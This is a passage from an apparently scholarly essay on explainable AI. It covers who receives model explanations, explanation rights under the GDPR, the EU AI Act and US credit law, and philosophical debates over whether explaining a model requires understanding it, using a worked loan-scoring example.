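Their better argument is that developers can repair the faults they find, but developers see only some of them. An applicant is the person most likely to notice a typing error in her application, provided that someone tells her which figures mattered. However, Miller and colleagues' own review of psychology gives some support to the worry about undeserved trust. People often prefer simple explanations to more probable ones, so an explanation can be popular with users and wrong.

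Preece and colleagues suggest serving both groups with layers of explanation that build on each other. For a system that recognises gorillas in wildlife photographs, the bottom layer ties the explanation to the inside of the model, for instance with an image showing which pixels mattered. The next layer describes those pixels in terms people use, such as the features of a gorilla's face. The top layer reassures people about the system's wider behaviour, for instance with examples showing that it does not mistake humans for gorillas. A user might read only the upper layers, and a developer could trace them back to the model, but this works only if the links between layers are sound.

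### Who used explanations inside organisations

The best-known evidence on who received explanations in practice comes from *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), which reports interviews with about fifty people at about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools. They mostly hoped the tools would help with debugging, and one wondered whether a model with 60 features would do just as well with five. They also wanted warnings when the data changed after launch, material for internal audits, and reasons to give to customers.

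The other thirty or so described how their organisations used explanations. The engineers who built the models received them most often, followed by experts such as loan officers. Bhatt and colleagues list eight deployed systems. Five gave explanations to engineers, three gave them to loan officers, insurance analysts or content moderators, and none gave them to the people affected. One of the systems concerned access to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. It gave engineers counterfactual explanations that would have suited patients well.

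Interviewees gave several reasons for this. Explanations often disagreed with what human experts believed, sometimes because the model had picked up a coincidence in the data. Engineers can use such a disagreement to look for a fault, but companies are reluctant to show it to customers. Realistic counterfactuals were hard to find, and some explanations took too long to compute while a customer waited. Companies also feared that outsiders could use explanations to reconstruct private training data. Some organisations had never decided what their explanations were for. One researcher said that senior managers strongly promoted explainability, but that it sometimes became a box-ticking exercise.

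These interviews covered a fairly small group of organisations, most of them members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies good practice. About half the people who described existing uses were engineers or research scientists, and a third were executives. They know more about explanations used inside the company than about what a customer later hears from a loan officer. Even so, it is striking that none of the eight systems provided explanations to the people affected. Bhatt and colleagues had chosen to study local explanations because these are usually the most relevant to end users.

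Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed people in industry and distinguished those who build models, those who try to break them and those who use their results. What counted as interpretable depended on a person's role, and the groups negotiated it as a project moved from planning to use. So people in a company other than the developer often receive explanations too, and have a say in what makes a good one.

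In 2020, Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues brought academics, companies, lawyers and policymakers together for a day, partly because these groups had talked so little to one another about explanations (*Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*). *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports on interviews about language-processing systems, in which practitioners still found it difficult to judge whether an explanation was good.

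*Position* (2026), which is unrelated to Biecek and Samek's paper, surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners about the methods they used. Thirty-four used post-hoc methods, and nine of those also used interpretable models. The remaining nine used only interpretable models. Only about a fifth of the 43 worked in industry, so the results reflect researchers' practices more than companies'. None of these studies repeats Bhatt and colleagues' comparison of who receives explanations, and the balance among recipients may well have changed since 2019, if only because chatbots now give explanations to anyone who asks.

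### EU data protection law

A company is not always free to keep its explanations in-house. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights against the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process their personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, if they have legal or similarly serious effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. A controller may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give her view, contest the decision and have a human step in.

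Article 15(1)(h) gives her a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision, and to information about its significance and expected consequences. The word "explanation" appears in neither article, only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and guides interpretation but is not binding by itself. Lawyers therefore disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation of a particular decision.

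The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled this on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and said the rest was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already met its obligation. The woman sued again, and that lawsuit reached the CJEU.

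The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of how the system worked and of the result it produced for her. The controller must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and she must be able to tell from it which of her data the controller used. It is meant to let her contest the decision, which she cannot do properly without knowing the reasons for it.

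An expert appointed in Austria had proposed giving her the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, the ranges of data that receive the same value, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. This would suit an auditor, but the CJEU held that a controller cannot meet its duty merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and the Austrian court must decide whether it suffices in her case.

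The CJEU said explicitly that the complexity of the operations does not relieve the controller of the duty to explain. But the controller does not necessarily have to know what happens inside a deep network. The bank in the loan example could rerun the network with a typical level of debt and find that the applicant would have scored 70. It is less clear whether that would fully describe the procedure and principles applied, since two networks with different internal parts can give the same answers.

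The explanation must also be true. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave the woman suggested that her credit was very good, yet the phone company had refused her for poor credit. The CJEU said that if there really were two different results, she was entitled to an explanation of the difference. A simple explanation would therefore be inadequate if it did not match the real decision.

Trade secrets can limit what the person affected sees, but a controller that claims secrecy must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much to pass on. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a business secret. This process may create two explanations, a detailed one for the authority and a plainer one for the person affected.

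The duty can also fall on a company that does not make the final decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. But if a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence, Article 22 may not apply, and the applicant may have to rely on other rules.

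### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers some cases in which a person makes the final decision. Its main duties concern "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. It divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. In the loan example, the bank is the deployer, and may also be the provider if it built the network itself.

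Article 13 requires the provider to design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions covering such matters as the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The article does not require the provider to explain to applicants why they were refused. But it does not exempt a provider whose model nobody can interpret, because the provider must still make the output usable.

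Article 86 lets a person ask a deployer to explain a decision that was based on the output of one of the listed high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must tell her clearly what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article excludes systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure, and it applies only where EU law does not already give her the same right.

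Article 86 makes no exception for deployers that do not understand their models, but it requires less detail about the model than the CJEU does under the GDPR. The bank might be able to comply by telling the applicant that a network scored her 30 out of 100, that the score was based mainly on her debts and credit history, and that the bank automatically refuses anyone below 50. Courts have not yet decided how much more, if anything, the bank must tell her.

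Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly beforehand. Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring. It applies from 2 August 2028 to systems that are products, or safety parts of products, under other EU safety laws.

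The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its starting date is still the general one of 2 August 2026, as shown in the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. The right to an explanation formally exists now, but a bank has a good argument that no system falls under it until then.

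For a high-risk system already in use when the new rules start, the Act generally applies only if the design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that launches its network in 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore stay outside the Act for years, although it would still have to obey the GDPR. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

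### Refusing credit in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since long before deep learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require a lender that rejects an applicant to state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender has this duty even if it bought its scoring model from another company.

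In its official interpretation, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) says that the reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It does not require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against someone. A letter can list "length of residence", for example, without adding that the applicant had lived at her address for too short a time. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

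This duty is narrower than the EU's. In the loan example, the lender might send the applicant a letter that lists her debt and her credit history. It would not have to tell her that fixing either problem would get her approved, or that the network subtracts extra points when both are present. She would know where to look for errors in her file, but not what to change first.

Even a short list depends on choices that the applicant cannot see. If the lender picks its reasons with SHAP and compares her to a reference applicant whose history is equally short, her history gets a value of zero and might not appear in the letter. The network still used it, so the letter could be inaccurate even though the lender calculated the values correctly.

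The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders must still comply with the requirement to give reasons when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. A lender could not excuse itself by saying that its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. The circular also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate. A second circular, from 2023, said that lenders could not tick the closest reason on the government's sample form if it was not the real one.

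The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 guidance documents withdrawn together, and the decision was not specifically about algorithms. The law firm Krieg DeVault describes a general policy of keeping guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden of compliance. The withdrawal did not change Regulation B, which still requires specific reasons and makes no exception for complex models. Not understanding its own network therefore probably still does not excuse a lender from giving specific reasons, but the circulars that stated this are no longer current guidance, and a court that disagreed with the CFPB's old view would have less guidance to argue against.

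## What it means to understand a model

To test the requirement that developers understand a model, we first have to decide what counts as understanding. An engineer who trained the bank's network, an analyst who can predict its scores and a lending expert who knows why heavy debt is risky could each claim to understand the network, but they know different things.

### Four kinds of understanding

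One kind of understanding is knowing how developers built and trained the model. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, points out that the programmers of a deep network know all the basic facts of this kind, including how each unit works, how the units connect and which training algorithm set the weights. They may still not know why the network does what it does, or why it is reliable. For example, an engineer cannot tell that a particular applicant will score 30 just from knowing that the bank trained its network on past repayments.

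Another kind of understanding is being able to predict what the model will do. In the loan example, anyone who has the table of four scores can do this perfectly for the cases it covers. They can also say how a change would affect the score, such as what the applicant would score if she had a typical level of debt. But the table fits both Network A, which subtracts an extra 15 points for having both problems, and Network B, which reaches the same scores in a different way. Someone can therefore predict every score without knowing which algorithm the network has learned.

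To find out which algorithm a model uses, researchers have to look at what happens between input and output. Zednik describes a 2018 study by Hupkes and colleagues of networks that had learned to work out sums with nested brackets, such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). There are at least two ways to work out such a sum. One is to start with the innermost bracket, which gives 2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1. The other is to go from left to right and flip the signs where the brackets require it, which gives 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1.

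Both methods give the right answer, but their running totals differ, so the totals can show which method a network uses. Just after reading the 3, a network that starts with the innermost bracket should be storing −1, and one that works from left to right should be storing 6. Hupkes and colleagues trained a second network to read such totals from the first network's internal activity, and the results fitted the left-to-right method better. Zednik notes that it isn't clear how anyone could use these readings to change what the network does.

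"Algorithm" has to mean more here than the full list of calculations, which developers already have. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that, unless researchers interpret a network's internal states, the only algorithm they can offer is the forward pass, which is every multiplication and addition from input to output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. If this is wrong for some network, there may be no shorter account of its algorithm. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, think searching for such an account is necessary for purposes such as safety, because explaining a system piece by piece does not show how it works as a whole.

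Finally, someone can know why the algorithm gives good answers. For the sums, the reason is the arithmetic fact that subtracting a bracket is the same as flipping the signs inside it. For the loans, the reason has to come from facts about borrowers. The extra 15 points make sense only if people with both problems fail to repay more often than the separate effects of debt and history would suggest.

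Zednik retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a network that learned to distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones. Photographers had taken all the pictures of friendly tanks in sunshine and all those of enemy tanks under cloud, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. An engineer could have known that the network measured the brightness of the sky, and predicted its outputs correctly, without knowing that brightness distinguished the tanks only because the two sets of pictures were taken in different weather.

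### The reasons missing from MYCIN's rules

Older AI programs show that people can know an algorithm completely without knowing the reasons for it. MYCIN, an expert system developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, helped doctors identify the bacteria causing an infection and choose a drug. People had written all of its rules, so it was not a black box to its developers.

When MYCIN asked a doctor for information, the doctor could type WHY. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types WHY three times. MYCIN first replies that the answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed, then that this will help determine whether the patient has received corticosteroids. Its third reply is that, in a patient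 with bacterial meningitis, steroids are evidence for *E. coli* and two other kinds of bacteria.

All three replies accurately reported what the program was doing. But MYCIN answered every WHY with the rule that needed the information and what that rule would conclude. It could not tell the doctor why steroids point to those bacteria. Steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection.

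Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. The rules came from experts, but GUIDON could not justify them to students because nobody had written the reasons down. His best-known example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule doesn't mention that the drug builds up in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that when he joined the project in 1975, he knew what every word in the rule meant but could not understand why it was correct.

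A student can apply the tetracycline rule correctly to almost every patient without knowing the reason for it, but would need the reason to decide whether to break the rule in an unusual case. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, an early version of Clancey's article, notes that experts can break a rule in such cases because they can reason about its justification. For example, if a seven-year-old had a deadly infection that only tetracycline could cure, a doctor who knew that the main danger was to the child's teeth and bones might well prescribe it.

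The order of MYCIN's questions could also mislead students. Some of the order was deliberate. For example, an expert had written a rule so that MYCIN checked for meningitis before checking whether the infection was bacterial, but had not recorded why. In other cases the order had no medical reason, because MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in the order people had entered them. A student who copied MYCIN's steps could not tell which parts of the order reflected a doctor's strategy.

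Human experts often lack reasons too. When Clancey and his colleagues asked doctors to justify rules that they believed and followed, the doctors very often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. If explaining a method requires knowing why it works, then many competent doctors cannot explain some of their own methods.

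A program that can only translate its code or its steps into English cannot tell users why those steps are reasonable. According to Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, this is because the reasons never appear in the code. Programmers need them while writing a procedure, but the computer can carry it out without them.

Swartout worked on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. Low potassium makes digitalis more likely to disturb the heart's rhythm, so a doctor may need to reduce the dose. A record of the program's steps would show the reduction but not the danger that justified it. Swartout's solution, *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983), was a system that created such programs and recorded the design decisions behind them. It could then use this record to justify what the finished program did.

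This solution works only if somebody had reasons to record. The bank's developers can write down why they chose their training data and the threshold of 50 points, but they can't do this for the extra 15 points in Network A. Nobody chose those points; the training program produced them by reducing the loss. If there is a good reason for the penalty, somebody has to discover it afterwards.

### Whether a list of weights is an explanation

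MYCIN's replies raise the question of whether a complete account of the steps is an explanation if nobody learns the reasons from it. Philosophers disagree about a similar question for deep networks. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that making a network more complex never makes it unexplainable.

Erasmus and colleagues begin their argument with the philosopher Carl Hempel's 1940s account of explanation. According to Hempel, people explain an event by deducing it from general laws and facts about the case. For example, a steel ball rolled across a table because magnets attract steel and somebody had moved a magnet close to it. A physicist could replace the simple law about magnets with several detailed laws about force and friction. The deduction would be harder to follow, but it would still be an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues make similar arguments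 for three other accounts, which explain events by citing statistical laws, causal processes or mechanisms.

Erasmus and colleagues apply this to a network that assesses the density of breast tissue in mammograms. Dense tissue raises the risk of cancer. The network has 18 layers, and its developers trained it on about 41,000 images. In clinical use, it sorted tissue into four categories and agreed with experts 90% of the time. To explain why it classified one image as dense, they would list all its weights and connections, the numbers that represent the image, and the rule that the output is the most probable category. The output follows from these by calculation. For Network A in the loan example, the same kind of explanation is short enough to read: 80 − 25 − 10 − 15 = 30.

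Hardly anyone could make sense of the list for the mammogram network. Erasmus and colleagues accept this, but they say the problem is a lack of understanding, which depends on the person as well as the explanation. In their view, people must be able to explain something to understand it, but being able to explain it is not enough. They use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand, and they count LIME and SHAP as interpretation methods. The trade-off that DARPA assumed between accuracy and explainability would then be between accuracy and how easily people can understand a model.

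Páez replies in *Axe the X in XAI* that this position is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means whatever caused the output, whether or not anyone knows the cause. It is false if the claim is that somebody can always give a true description of the causes. The charge of triviality does not apply to Erasmus and colleagues, who had already rejected the trivial meaning because people who ask for explainable AI want explanations that somebody can state.

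Páez argues that the position is false because a list of weights contains no laws. Hempel required laws to be general, and the list describes one particular artefact. This is a reasonable objection to calling the list an explanation in Hempel's sense. But earlier in the chapter, Páez compares a trained model to a law of nature because it covers infinitely many possible inputs. Network A's formula applies to every applicant, and it shows why this applicant scored 30, whether or not philosophers call it a law.

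Páez also argues that people cannot check whether a description of a network's weights is true, because they have no direct access to its hidden layers. He supports this with a textbook definition, under which a model is identifiable if enough training data would rule out all but one setting of its weights. Deep networks are usually not identifiable. For example, if a developer swaps two units in the same layer along with all their connections, the weights are in different places but the outputs stay the same.

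This shows that the data cannot determine which weights a network has, but it does not show that people cannot find out. No one can tell from a list of applicants and scores whether the bank uses Network A or Network B, but an engineer who has the file can open it and look. She can also repeat the calculation by hand, or with separate software, and check that it gives 30. Páez's claim is true of outsiders who can only submit inputs and see outputs because they don't have permission to see the file, such as the customers of a company that keeps its model on its own computers.

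An earlier article by Páez, *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), also claims that many deep networks are random, so that even someone who examined all the weights could not trace a particular decision. Randomness in training affects which weights a network ends up with, but once training is over, the same input normally produces the same output. Páez accepts in *Axe the X in XAI* that a trained model does not behave randomly. Chatbots usually choose their words partly by chance, but they do so using probabilities that the network has calculated, and a developer can record each choice.

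Páez's best objection is that someone who could see every weight would still not know how the weights relate to features of the input, such as the shapes in a mammogram. Erasmus and colleagues would agree and call this a lack of understanding. So a developer can give a true and complete account of how a network calculated its output, but both sides accept that this account gives most people very little of what they want.

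### Success as the test of understanding

Páez would rather ask whether people understand than argue about what counts as an explanation. He adopts the idea, defended by philosophers such as Henk de Regt and Petri Ylikoski, that people understand something if they can use what they know about it, for example to say what would happen if something were different or to repair a fault. De Regt imagines a student who can answer that carbon dioxide causes global warming but knows nothing about the greenhouse effect. A few further questions would reveal that the student doesn't understand how carbon dioxide produces the warming.

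This definition lets researchers set people tasks and measure how well they do, rather than guess what is going on in their heads or rely on their feeling of having understood. Researchers can also set different tasks for different groups. For example, they can ask developers to find a fault and applicants to decide what to change before applying again.

The result depends heavily on which tasks they choose. Someone with the table of four loan scores could predict those scores, but would fail if asked to change the unit that causes the extra penalty. The student who has memorised the tetracycline rule would do well on ordinary patients and badly on the exceptional one. Some successes require hardly any understanding. An applicant could game a system, which Páez lists as a possible sign of understanding it, by copying an answer that worked for a friend.

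Páez accepts that understanding comes in degrees and that the right test depends on the situation. He also says in his earlier article that knowing only what a system does falls well short of what explainable AI is supposed to provide. So his definition works best for testing a kind of understanding that somebody has already specified.

Páez recommends surrogate models, such as short decision trees, as a way to provide understanding because they show how features combine. He thinks a single counterfactual tells people how to change an output but not why it changes. But surrogates do not match the original model exactly, so he has to give up the traditional requirement that explanations be true.

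### Explanations that are partly false

Chemists once believed that burning objects release a substance called phlogiston. If explanations did not have to be true, this theory would still explain fire. Critics of post-hoc methods have a similar complaint, which Fleisher calls the rationalisation objection. LIME's simple sum works differently from the network and sometimes gives different outputs, so the critics conclude that its explanation is a plausible but made-up story about the network. Babic and colleagues, whom Fleisher quotes, call the result "ersatz understanding".

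Fleisher accepts that LIME differs from the network in both ways, but denies that this prevents it from providing real understanding. Scientists often use models that they know to be partly false. One is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

Here P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. The usual derivation treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another. No real molecules are like this, but students who learn the law still understand something about why a sealed container may burst when heated. The van der Waals equation corrects for molecular size and attraction, which makes it more accurate but harder to use.

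Fleisher's other example is about vampire bats, which share blood with bats that have failed to feed. Biologists have used a model to explain how this sharing could evolve. In the model, bats do better in the long run by helping those that help them. It assumes that bats interact only in pairs, reproduce asexually and belong to an infinitely large population. These assumptions are false, but they exclude other influences so that biologists can study the effect of returning favours.

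Scientists call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. According to Fleisher, useful idealisations make a model simple enough to understand, draw attention to what makes little difference, and isolate the pattern that people want to study. He argues that LIME can do the same. It replaces a complicated network with a short sum and greys out the parts of an image that hardly affect the output.

The loan example supports him. LIME's sum began at 86.7 points and subtracted 35 for heavy debt and 20 for a short history.

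| Debt | Credit history | Network's score | LIME's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 80 | 86.7 |
| Heavy | Typical | 55 | 51.7 |
| Typical | Short | 70 | 66.7 |
| Heavy | Short | 30 | 31.7 |

The sum gets every score wrong and leaves out the interaction, yet it gives the right decision in all four cases. Someone using it would correctly conclude that either problem alone is acceptable but both together are not. But if the bank raised its threshold from 50 to 53, the sum would wrongly predict a refusal for an applicant with heavy debt and a typical history.

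Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law stops working, but a loan officer who receives a LIME explanation usually doesn't know when its approximation fails. The comparison with science is also weaker when readers can't tell which parts of an explanation are deliberately false. A physicist knows that real molecules attract one another, but a doctor who sees that LIME has greyed out part of an X-ray may believe that the network ignored that part completely. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin treats such mismatches between explanation and model as a reason to avoid surrogates in important decisions.

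Fleisher thinks an explanation can be partly false and still help, but it must be right about the factors it names. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because of her low income, he says, her income must really have driven the decision. The explanation can still simplify how the network combines debt and history. The person using it also needs to know roughly where the simplification fails, or they may trust it in cases where it is wrong.

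### Matching the question to the person

Which simplifications are acceptable depends on what someone wants to know, so Zednik starts from people's questions. He borrows a framework from the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued that researchers should study systems such as human vision at three levels. The computational level concerns what a system does and why this is appropriate in its environment. The algorithmic level concerns how the system does it, and the implementational level concerns where in the brain or machine this happens. Zednik assigns each question to the people who most need an answer.

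| Question | Marr's level | Answer in the loan example | Who mainly needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the system do? | Computational | It gives 30 points to an applicant with heavy debt and a short history | Staff who enter data and receive scores |
| Why does it do that? | Computational | Past borrowers like her often failed to repay | Staff who make decisions, auditors, applicants and past borrowers |
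| How does it do that? | Algorithmic | It subtracts an extra 15 points when both problems are present | Developers |
| Where does it happen? | Implementational | On particular chips in a particular data centre | Mostly developers, especially hardware engineers |

Three of these questions correspond to being able to predict what a model will do, knowing its algorithm and knowing why the algorithm works. The table has no row for knowing how developers trained the model, because Zednik distinguishes the program a network has learned from the learning algorithm that produced it. The "where" question can matter to people other than developers. For example, applicants may want to know which country their data is stored in, because privacy laws differ.

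Zednik points out that many people do not need to look inside the black box. To find out why a loan applicant's score is appropriate, they have to look at the world outside the model, such as the history of past borrowers. Developers do have to look inside, because they need to change what the network does. For example, Zednik describes a 2018 study in which Bau and colleagues examined a network that generated pictures of churches and found groups of units associated with trees. When they switched these units off, the trees disappeared, but the overall quality of the pictures remained good.

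The table matches questions to people too neatly. Zednik thinks applicants mainly need to know why, but to improve her next application, this applicant might need a counterfactual, such as the score she would get with typical debt. That is closer to his definition of what a system does. To argue that the extra 15 points were unfair, she would also need to know how the network combines debt and history. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) argues that fully understanding a network requires all three of Marr's levels, although one study may not be able to cover all three.

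Questions about why can also be harder to answer than Zednik suggests. He discusses images that highlight the pixels responsible for a network's output. When the highlighted pixels look like a handwritten 2, he concludes that the network answered "2" because the picture shows a 2. But some of those pixels might be suppressor variables, which the network uses only to cancel out a disturbance, and the highlighting alone would not show this.

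This knowledge may belong to different people. An engineer may know that Network A subtracts an extra 15 points but not know whether that is sensible. A lending expert may know that borrowers with both problems are a greater risk without having seen the network. The bank would then have the knowledge it needs to explain and justify the penalty, although no single employee would fully understand it.

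## Whether the explainer must understand

Several employees of the bank may each know a part of how its network works, or none of them may know. According to the understanding requirement, the bank then has no business explaining the network's decisions to applicants. The argument for this has four steps:

1. To explain an output to someone is to try to give them understanding of it.
2. Nobody can properly give understanding that they lack.
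3. Developers do not understand how deep networks reach their outputs.
4. So explaining outputs to users must wait until developers understand the networks.

Premise 3 depends on evidence about real networks, so we can assume for now that it is true. Premise 2 causes most of the philosophical trouble, because "properly" can mean several things. Explaining without understanding may be impossible, like giving away money you don't have. It may be possible but improper, like promising something you don't know you can deliver. Or it may only be unreliable, because an explainer who doesn't understand won't notice mistakes.

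### Versions of the argument in AI research

In *Explaining the Explainable AI*, IBM researcher Dhurandhar (2020) conjectures that explaining a model has two stages. Somebody first finds out how the model makes its decisions, and then somebody conveys this to the user in a form the user can understand. He thinks most methods mix up the two stages by looking immediately for an explanation that is both true to the model and short enough to read.

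Dhurandhar uses a small example to show a practical benefit of separating understanding from explanation. His black box was a fifth-degree polynomial curve with random noise added. When he fitted a straight line directly to it, the average squared error was 2.29. When he fitted a simpler curve first and then fitted a line to that curve, the error was less than half as large. The user gets a straight line either way, but the line is better if the analyst first builds an intermediate model that the user never sees.

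However, the first stage requires much less understanding than premise 3 says developers lack. Dhurandhar counts this stage as done when a simpler model imitates the black box well. With such a model, an analyst can predict what the network will do without knowing which algorithm it has learned.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, comes closer to premise 2, but his explainer is the AI system itself. He cites a theorem by the mathematician Arthur Charlesworth, which implies that no agent, human or artificial, can comprehend itself by a certain strict, deductive standard. Yampolskiy thinks it reasonable to conclude that a system that doesn't comprehend itself could not explain itself.

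People fail Charlesworth's standard too, yet they can usually explain why they took an umbrella. If explaining yourself requires only this ordinary self-knowledge, the theorem does not show that AI systems lack it. Yampolskiy also worries, independently of the theorem, that people who get used to accepting a system's answers without explanations will not be able to tell when the answers become wrong or manipulative.

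Two everyday cases help test the different readings of premise 2. In the first, a doctor prescribes acetaminophen (paracetamol). Afroogh and colleagues point out that people have used this drug safely for decades, although scientists still do not fully know how it works. In the second, a clerk at the bank runs a SHAP tool on the applicant's file and reads out the result, −32.5 for debt and −17.5 for credit history, without knowing how the network or the tool works.

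### Whether it is impossible

The doctor can easily explain that she prescribed the drug because her patient was in pain and clinical trials have shown that it relieves pain. She cannot explain how it does so. This fits even the strictest reading of premise 2, because she explains only what she understands. But it also shows that someone can explain a decision to rely on a mechanism without understanding the mechanism.

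The clerk is a harder case because he seems to explain a score he does not understand. Whether he really explains it depends on what explaining is. The philosopher Peter Achinstein defined it in 1983 as saying something with the intention of making a fact or event understandable, and the clerk can have that intention. But Gaszczyk says in *Helping others to understand* that Achinstein, in his full account, also expects the speaker to understand. In *Functional explaining*, Wilkenfeld (2014) instead defines explanations by their effect, as the sort of thing that brings about understanding under the right circumstances and in the right way. On that definition, the clerk's numbers would be an explanation if the applicant came to understand her refusal through them, whatever the clerk intended.

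Gaszczyk discusses a similar case, in which a teacher reads a textbook aloud without understanding any of it, yet the students may still learn the subject. He suggests that the teacher is not really explaining, because she doesn't intend to explain anything and is only uttering sentences. That would save the claim that explaining without understanding is impossible, but only by narrowing the word "explain". A bank or a regulator would care whether people come to understand the subject, and the students still do.

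However, somebody who understood the subject wrote the textbook. The case therefore shows only that whoever or whatever delivers an explanation need not understand it. It leaves open whether an explanation could be any good if nobody had ever understood it.

Skow, in *Against understanding (as a condition on explanation)*, separates the answer to a why-question from the act of giving it. He argues that theories of explanation should cover only what counts as an answer. He also denies that knowing the answer to a why-question is enough for understanding why. If he is right, someone can know a correct answer and pass it on without understanding what it explains. For example, a child who has heard from a reliable adult that the moon causes the tides can correctly tell a friend what causes them.

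Psychologists have also studied what people ordinarily count as an explanation. In a 2014 study by Waskan and colleagues, participants read about a scientist's computer model of gamma-ray bursts. They agreed more strongly that the model was an explanation if it had helped somebody understand the bursts than if it was too complex for anyone to understand, even though the complex model predicted the bursts well. This counts against Erasmus and colleagues' use of the everyday word "explanation" for an unreadable list of weights.

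Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2018), in *Explanation classification depends on understanding*, tested whose understanding matters. They adapted a well-known story in which a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits but also harm the environment. The chairman says he cares only about profit and goes ahead. Earlier studies had found that people's judgements of what the chairman intended or knew shifted depending on whether the side effect was good or bad, or broke an accepted standard. Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo used this shift as a sign that a judgement depends on what people think is going on in someone's mind.

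In their first experiment, with 209 participants, the shift also appeared in judgements of what the chairman understood. In the second, with 292, it appeared in judgements of whether the vice-president had offered an explanation. Ratings averaged 5.80 on a seven-point scale when the programme broke the standard and 5.46 when it complied, although he gave the same description of how the programme worked in both cases. So whether people call something an explanation seems to depend partly on their beliefs about the minds of the people involved.

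The third experiment tested this directly. In every version of the story, the vice-president said that the programme would increase production and so raise carbon emissions by 25%. Some of the 382 participants read that he understood why this would harm the environment. Others read that he did not, although he was completely confident in the prediction about emissions. The versions also differed in whether the chairman understood. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the vice-president had offered an explanation.

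| Vice-president (explainer) | Chairman (recipient) | Average rating, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Understands | Understands | 5.70 |
| Understands | Does not understand | 4.78 |
| Does not understand | Understands | 3.93 |
| Does not understand | Does not understand | 3.08 |

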